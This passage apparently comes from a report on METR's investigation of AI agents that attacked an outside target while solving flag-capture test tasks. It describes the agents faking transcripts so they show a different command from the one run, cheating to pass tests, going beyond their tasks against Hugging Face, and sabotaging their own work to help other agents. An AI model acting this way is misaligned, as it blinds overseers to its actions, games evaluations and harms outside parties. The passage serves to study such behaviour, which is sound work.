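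METR calls its answers preliminary and is less sure of them than it would be for a simpler incident. Its staff did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. About 5% of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 95% or so were copies of an internal model that METR could not question because OpenAI had deactivated it. Commenters on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised its narrow scope and OpenAI's power to remove material.

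The transcripts were not fully reliable because the agents had learned to run one command while making the transcript show another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. This resembles the tampered camera in the SmartVault, although METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents showed no sign of trying to fake their chains of thought.

The messages use the agents' own jargon, but METR could usually work it out from context. For example, an agent was "poisoned" if it had already seen a flag it was not supposed to have. The motives the agents expressed fit ordinary human ideas about cheating, reputation and helping colleagues, which counts against the premise that an AI's goals will involve concepts people lack. However, the messages could not reveal a motive that the agents did not or could not put into words.

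To predict the attack, an observer would have needed to know both that the agents wanted to pass the test and that they held a false belief. Without that belief, they could have submitted the flags and stopped. Even with this knowledge, the observer would have found some of their behaviour surprising. Several agents took steps that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One OpenAI researcher suggested that earlier training to collaborate could explain this, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

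Researchers could test METR's explanation more directly by rerunning the tasks and telling some agents, truthfully, that nothing would read their transcripts. If the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, those told this should submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone.
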